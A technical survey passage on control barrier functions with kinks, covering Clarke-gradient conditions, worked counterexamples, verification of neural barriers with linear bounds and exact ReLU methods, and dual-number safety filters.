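Safe sets often have corners. A robot in a room must satisfy several constraints hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 at once, and the natural barrier is the minimum of the hᵢ, which has a kink wherever two of them tie for smallest. A barrier that is a ReLU network also has kinks. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (Freire and Nicotra, 2025) defines h as the smallest safety margin that the plant would ever reach if a backup controller took over now. This h can also have a kink where the predicted margin reaches its minimum at two different times.

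At a kink, the condition has to hold for every element of the Clarke gradient, which is the Clarke Jacobian of a function with one output:

ζ·F(x) ≥ −α·h(x) for every ζ in ∂h(x) and every x in C.

He and colleagues prove invariance from this condition for any Lipschitz h. The mean-value inclusion shows why the condition is enough. Over a short time s, h changes by ζ·(x(t + s) − x(t)), where ζ is a Clarke element at some point on the segment between the two states. As s goes to zero, the segment shrinks to x(t), so the limits of ζ lie in ∂h(x(t)). The rate of change of h exists at almost every time, and dividing the change by s and taking the limit shows that it equals ζ·F(x) for some ζ in ∂h(x(t)). By the condition, this rate is at least −αh. The rest of the proof is the same as for a smooth barrier. The argument also covers trajectories that run along a kink for some time.

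If h is a minimum of smooth functions, ∂h(x) is the convex hull of the gradients of the functions that attain the minimum at x. The condition is linear in ζ, so a command that satisfies it for each of these gradients satisfies it for the whole hull.

Suppose a plant with two states, two commands and ẋ = u must stay in the safe set x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1. The barrier is h = min(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂). At the corner (1, 1), both terms of the minimum equal 0, and their gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A filter that uses only the first gradient requires u₁ ≤ 0 and leaves u₂ free, so it accepts u = (0, 1). Holding this command for 0.01 time units moves the state to (1, 1.01), outside the safe set.

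Averaging the gradients does not help, because the average (−½, −½) gives the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, which allows u = (−1, 1) and again lets x₂ rise above 1. Enforcing the constraints from both gradients gives u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0, which are exactly the conditions for a constant command to keep the state in the set. Holding the command constant over a time step does not cause the failure by itself. With the single constraint x₁ ≤ 1, the filter requires u₁ ≤ α(1 − x₁), so in a time step Δt the state covers at most a fraction αΔt of the remaining distance and never overshoots if αΔt ≤ 1.

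### One command for all gradients

Checking that some command works for each ordinary gradient is not enough, as an example from Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, shows. The plant is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

and the proposed barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU units can represent. Its set C is a diamond. Wherever the ordinary gradient exists, u enters ḣ with the coefficient 1 or −1, so a large enough command of the right sign satisfies the condition. Yet many states leave the diamond whatever the controller does. If x₂ is above 0.2, then x₁ is below 0.8 inside the diamond, so x₂ rises at a rate of more than 0.2 and the state is outside within 4 time units.

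The problem is at the top of the diamond, (0, 1). The gradient is (1, −1) just to the left, which requires u ≥ 5, and (−1, −1) just to the right, which requires u ≤ −5. No command satisfies both. The midpoint of the two gradients, (0, −1), shows this directly, because it gives a rate of −5 for every u.

This is a reason to include averages in the Clarke gradient. If the allowed commands form a closed, bounded and convex set, the minimax theorem implies that a single command can satisfy the condition for all Clarke elements exactly when each element, averages included, has some command that satisfies it. A verifier that checks only ordinary gradients omits the averages, so it can accept the diamond.

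This conflict cannot arise if the controller is fixed and continuous, because if the condition holds at the differentiable points near a kink, it then also holds for every Clarke element at the kink. The contraction inequality extends to kinks in the same way.

When the safe set is a union, Clarke's condition can reject a command that is safe at one state but would make a continuous controller unsafe at nearby states. Suppose the state is safe if x₁ ≤ 1 or x₂ ≤ 1, so that h = max(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂) and the unsafe states fill a quadrant. From (1, 1), holding u = (0, 1) moves the state safely along the edge of that quadrant. This command satisfies the Dini condition, since the derivative of h in this direction is 0, but violates Clarke's condition, since the gradient of 1 − x₂ gives −1. A continuous controller that chooses (0, 1) at the corner still has u₂ > 0 at states slightly to the right,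 such as (1.001, 1), and pushes them up into the unsafe quadrant.

### Verifying a neural barrier with linear bounds

To verify a learned barrier, a program has to check the condition throughout a region. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this by placing a linear function below the left side of

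∇h·f + max over u of (∇h·g)u + αh ≥ 0

on each small piece of the state space. Their test networks have tanh units, so h is smooth.

The network's gradient is a product of layer Jacobians. The method uses the usual linear bounds on each unit's output and adds linear upper and lower bounds on each unit's slope. The slope of tanh varies with its input, and the added bounds capture part of that variation.

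Multiplying two layers creates products pq in which both factors vary. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The upper limits of p and q give a second lower bound on pq, and mixing upper and lower limits gives two upper bounds. These four bounds are McCormick relaxations. Vertovec and colleagues average the two lower bounds and average the two upper bounds. For example, let p = x and q = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Interval multiplication gives [0, 1], the averaged linear bounds give [0, ½], and the true range is [0, ¼]. The program starts with the last layer and multiplies in one earlier layer at a time, until linear functions of the state bound each entry of the gradient from above and below.

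The program then approximates the plant on each piece by a first-order Taylor expansion plus an interval for the remainder, computed from bounds on second derivatives. It uses another McCormick step to multiply the plant's bounds by the gradient's bounds. Because the condition is linear in u, the program only needs to consider the two ends of each command's range.

This last step contains an error as printed. For a command u with coefficient v, the formula uses the lower bound on v at both ends of u's range. If u and v can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the formula gives the command a contribution of 1, although the actual contribution is 0 where v = 0. For negative commands, the formula should use the upper bound on v. The results for the two benchmarks with commands are therefore proofs only if the software uses the correct formula.

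Each piece is a simplex, which is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in three dimensions. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a vertex, so evaluating the linear lower bound at the vertices is enough to check the whole piece. If the lower bound doesn't prove the condition, the program uses upper bounds to look for a state that violates it. If that is also inconclusive, the program cuts the simplex in two at its longest edge and repeats the test on both parts. It cuts most often where h or the left side of the condition is close to zero.

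The program completely verified all six benchmarks in the table. They include a two-state system that must avoid a disc and a four-state cart that must stay within two metres of the centre while balancing a pole. dReal, the SMT solver from the earlier comparison of Lyapunov proofs, received the same networks.

| Units in the hidden layers | Pieces examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
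|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | N/A |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | N/A |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster on a computer with an old consumer graphics card. The larger network took about 16 milliseconds per piece, compared with 1 millisecond for the network in the row above it. The number of pieces depends more on the system than on the size of the network, and it exceeded three million for the small network in the last row.

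The software also accepts ReLU networks, with the usual slope interval [0, 1] for undecided units. If the program selects one command for the whole piece, the proof remains valid at kinks, because that command works for every gradient within the bounds, including every Clarke element.

### Exact verification of ReLU barriers

If h is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each activation region, so the boundary h = 0 consists of flat pieces. Zhang and colleagues use this structure to test exactly whether the boundary contains a state at which no allowed command stops h from becoming negative. Their program covers the state space with boxes and uses interval and linear bounds to discard those that the boundary cannot cross. It then lists the activation patterns that occur in the remaining boxes and solves a nonlinear optimisation problem for each pattern to find out whether such a state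 exists.

The program repeats this search wherever several regions meet. At such a state, it must find a command that keeps the state in one of these regions for a moment without lowering h there. The diamond fails this test at (0, 1). The program considers all allowed commands, so it doesn't reject a valid barrier merely because one controller violates the condition. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods tied to a single controller can wrongly reject such a barrier.

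Listing the places where regions meet is the most expensive step. According to Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, the work grows exponentially with the number of regions that contain boundary states. They avoid it for a fixed closed loop F that is locally Lipschitz. Under mild assumptions on the shape of C, they prove that C is forward invariant if and only if

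∇h·F(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state x in each region that the boundary passes through or shares a face with. The places where regions meet need no separate check, because F is continuous and the inequality extends to them from the regions around them.

Their program finds one such region with interval bounds, then follows the boundary from each region to its neighbours. In each region, an SMT solver or an optimiser searches for a boundary state where the inequality fails. Such a state proves that C is not forward invariant. A counterexample from Vertovec and colleagues' program is weaker evidence because it disproves the condition only for α = 1, the value they fixed. A larger α might work.

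Ren and colleagues also criticise verifiers that assign ReLU a definite slope at 0. For example, the one-dimensional network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so C is the set x ≥ 0. A verifier that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 computes ∇h = 0 at the boundary x = 0. The barrier condition there reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every plant, including ẋ = −1, whose state leaves C immediately from that point. The result is a false proof of safety, whereas the same convention made a stable system look unstable with the running controller.

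Training can also make exact verification easier. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) penalises barriers whose boundary crosses many activation regions. It also tries a faster, slightly stricter test on each flat piece, and uses the exact test only if that fails. In simulations, this made verification much faster and maintained the quality of the barriers.

An exact test of invariance examines only the boundary of C, which has one dimension fewer than the state space, but if the plant is nonlinear, the test still has to solve a nonlinear problem on each flat piece. Linear bounds have to cover all of C. Covering the interior is useful if a filter will enforce the condition, because the filter needs a suitable command there as well as on the boundary. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare run times with the ReLU methods because their own networks use tanh.

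### Dual numbers at run time

A filter needs the value and slope of h only at the current state. Kamaldar (2026), in *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions*, computes them with dual numbers for barriers of the form h = min hᵢ, where the hᵢ are known smooth functions. Evaluating hᵢ at x + f(x)ε returns hᵢ(x) + (∇hᵢ·f)ε, which contains the constraint's value and its rate of change when u = 0. One more pass for each command, with the matching column of g in place of f, gives that command's coefficient in that rate. A pass takes at most four times as many arithmetic operations as evaluating h alone, regardless of how many constraints tie for the minimum.

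The program finds the minimum by comparing only the value parts, and it breaks ties by choosing the constraint listed first. At the corner (1, 1), the pass for u₁ gives 0 − ε for the first constraint and 0 + 0ε for the second. The values tie, so the program returns 0 − ε. The pass for u₂ again selects the first constraint and returns 0 + 0ε. The two passes give the gradient (−1, 0), which is one vertex of the Clarke gradient. Listing the constraints in the opposite order gives the other vertex, (0, −1).

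Kamaldar uses a corner like this one to show that enforcing a single vertex is unsafe. His filter instead enforces every constraint whose value is within a small margin δ > 0 of the minimum. Suppose a trajectory is about to leave C because hᵢ is about to become negative. At that moment hᵢ = h = 0, so hᵢ is within δ of the minimum and remains so for a short time. The filter enforces ḣᵢ ≥ −α(hᵢ) throughout that time, so hᵢ cannot become negative.

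The filter uses the derivatives of all the nearly active constraints, which the program computes before it compares the constraints, so the proof does not depend on which vertex the minimum selects. Any exact method for differentiating smooth functions could supply these derivatives, but dual numbers do so in a short calculation with a predictable run time, which matters for certifying embedded software.

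The theorem assumes that one command satisfies all the tied constraints. Kamaldar remarks that this is equivalent to each constraint being satisfied by some command, which may differ between constraints. The diamond, whose barrier function is the minimum of four linear functions, is a counterexample to this remark, but the theorem doesn't rely on it.

It also assumes that the filtered command is a Lipschitz function of the state, which is false in one of the paper's own simulations. A robot moves inside a unit square with α(h) = 5h and δ = 0.05. As it slides up the right-hand wall and comes within 0.05 of the top wall, the top wall's constraint switches on and abruptly reduces the robot's speed from about 0.275 to 0.25. The robot stays in the square up to rounding error, and the safety argument still holds despite such jumps, because when a constraint is close to failing at one state, the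 filter also enforces it at all nearby states.

In another simulation, the command sets the robot's acceleration, so it affects ḧ rather than ḣ. The program keeps terms up to ε² to obtain second derivatives, and the robot passes safely through a gap of width 0.1 between two discs. Kamaldar argues that the two constraints are always compatible because their coefficient vectors point in different directions and are linearly independent. This argument fails on the line between the discs' centres, where the vectors point in opposite directions and so are linearly dependent, although in this example some command still satisfies both constraints there.

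These calculations each concern a single state. An analysis over regions is still needed to prove before deployment that the filter will always find a command, and to ensure that ḣᵢ + αhᵢ stays nonnegative between samples. If ḣᵢ + αhᵢ can change at a rate of at most K while the computer holds a command for a time Δt, then requiring ḣᵢ + αhᵢ ≥ KΔt at each sample keeps it nonnegative until the next one. Static analysis can provide K by bounding slopes over all states that the plant can reach in that time.

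The method does not extend directly to a barrier that is a ReLU network. If the slope at the kink is set to 0, the one-dimensional ReLU barrier from the previous subsection again gets a zero gradient at x = 0, and the filter then has no constraint to enforce. Nested minima and maxima can also produce wrong slopes. The function max(min(x, −x), 0) is zero everywhere, but Kamaldar shows that the dual evaluation returns slope 1 at x = 0. For a learned ReLU barrier, dual intervals on a small box around the current state would give a sound but possibly loose bound on all nearby gradients.

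### Smoothing the barrier or keeping the kinks

A designer can avoid sets of gradients by replacing the minimum with a smooth function. A common choice for p constraints is

h_τ = −τ·ln(e^(−h₁/τ) + … + e^(−hₚ/τ)),

which lies between h − τ·ln p and h. Every state with h_τ ≥ 0 also has h ≥ 0, so a proof for h_τ is sound for the original constraints, but it covers a smaller set. In the corner example, τ = 0.1 moves the corner from (1, 1) to about (0.93, 0.93), and τ = 1 moves it to about (0.31, 0.31). In the middle of the gap between Kamaldar's discs, both constraints equal 0.0975. The smoothed barrier is positive there only if τ is below about 0.14, so with a larger τ the gap is closed.

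Making τ smaller recovers the lost states but makes the gradient change more abruptly. In the corner example, the gradient's entries can change at a rate of up to 1/(4τ) as one coordinate changes, which is 2.5 for τ = 0.1 and 250 for τ = 0.001. Methods that bound second derivatives then need smaller boxes, and the constant K for the time between samples grows. Kamaldar also warns of numerical problems at small τ.

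A learned barrier has no prescribed shape to preserve, so a smooth tanh network can serve as the barrier itself, and the proof involves no smoothing error. Vertovec and colleagues report that tanh consistently gave the largest invariant sets in their tests. However, the boundary of a ReLU barrier consists of finitely many flat pieces, which makes exact verification possible.

Keeping the kinks in a barrier function preserves the whole safe set but can require more computation. He et al. study plants that follow different linear equations in different regions, and they build the barrier from predicted trajectories. Their filter enforces the barrier condition for every pair of elements from the Clarke derivatives of the constraint and the prediction. If a trajectory runs along the border between two regions, the prediction's single derivative matrix is replaced by a set of several, and one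 of their two-state examples has four. Their safety theorem also assumes that the filter's command is Lipschitz, and they leave the conditions under which this holds to future work.

Jumps in the command are most dangerous when the safe set is a union. The earlier plant ẋ = u, for example, has to avoid the quadrant x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1. At the corner (1, 1), the state can pass safely on either side, with u = (0, 1) or u = (1, 0). If the controller switches rapidly between these commands, the average motion is (½, ½), which leads into the unsafe quadrant. This cannot happen when the barrier function is a minimum, because the average of two commands that satisfy all the tied constraints also satisfies them. Kamaldar's theorem for combinations of minima and maxima assumes a Lipschitz command, which excludes such switching.

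Smoothing the maximum would make the command continuous, but it can stop the robot unnecessarily. The smooth version has to lie below the true maximum to be sound. On the diagonal its gradient points along (−1, −1), so at its boundary the filter requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0. A robot heading straight for the corner with u = (1, 1) then gets the command (0, 0) and stops, although it could have passed safely on either side.
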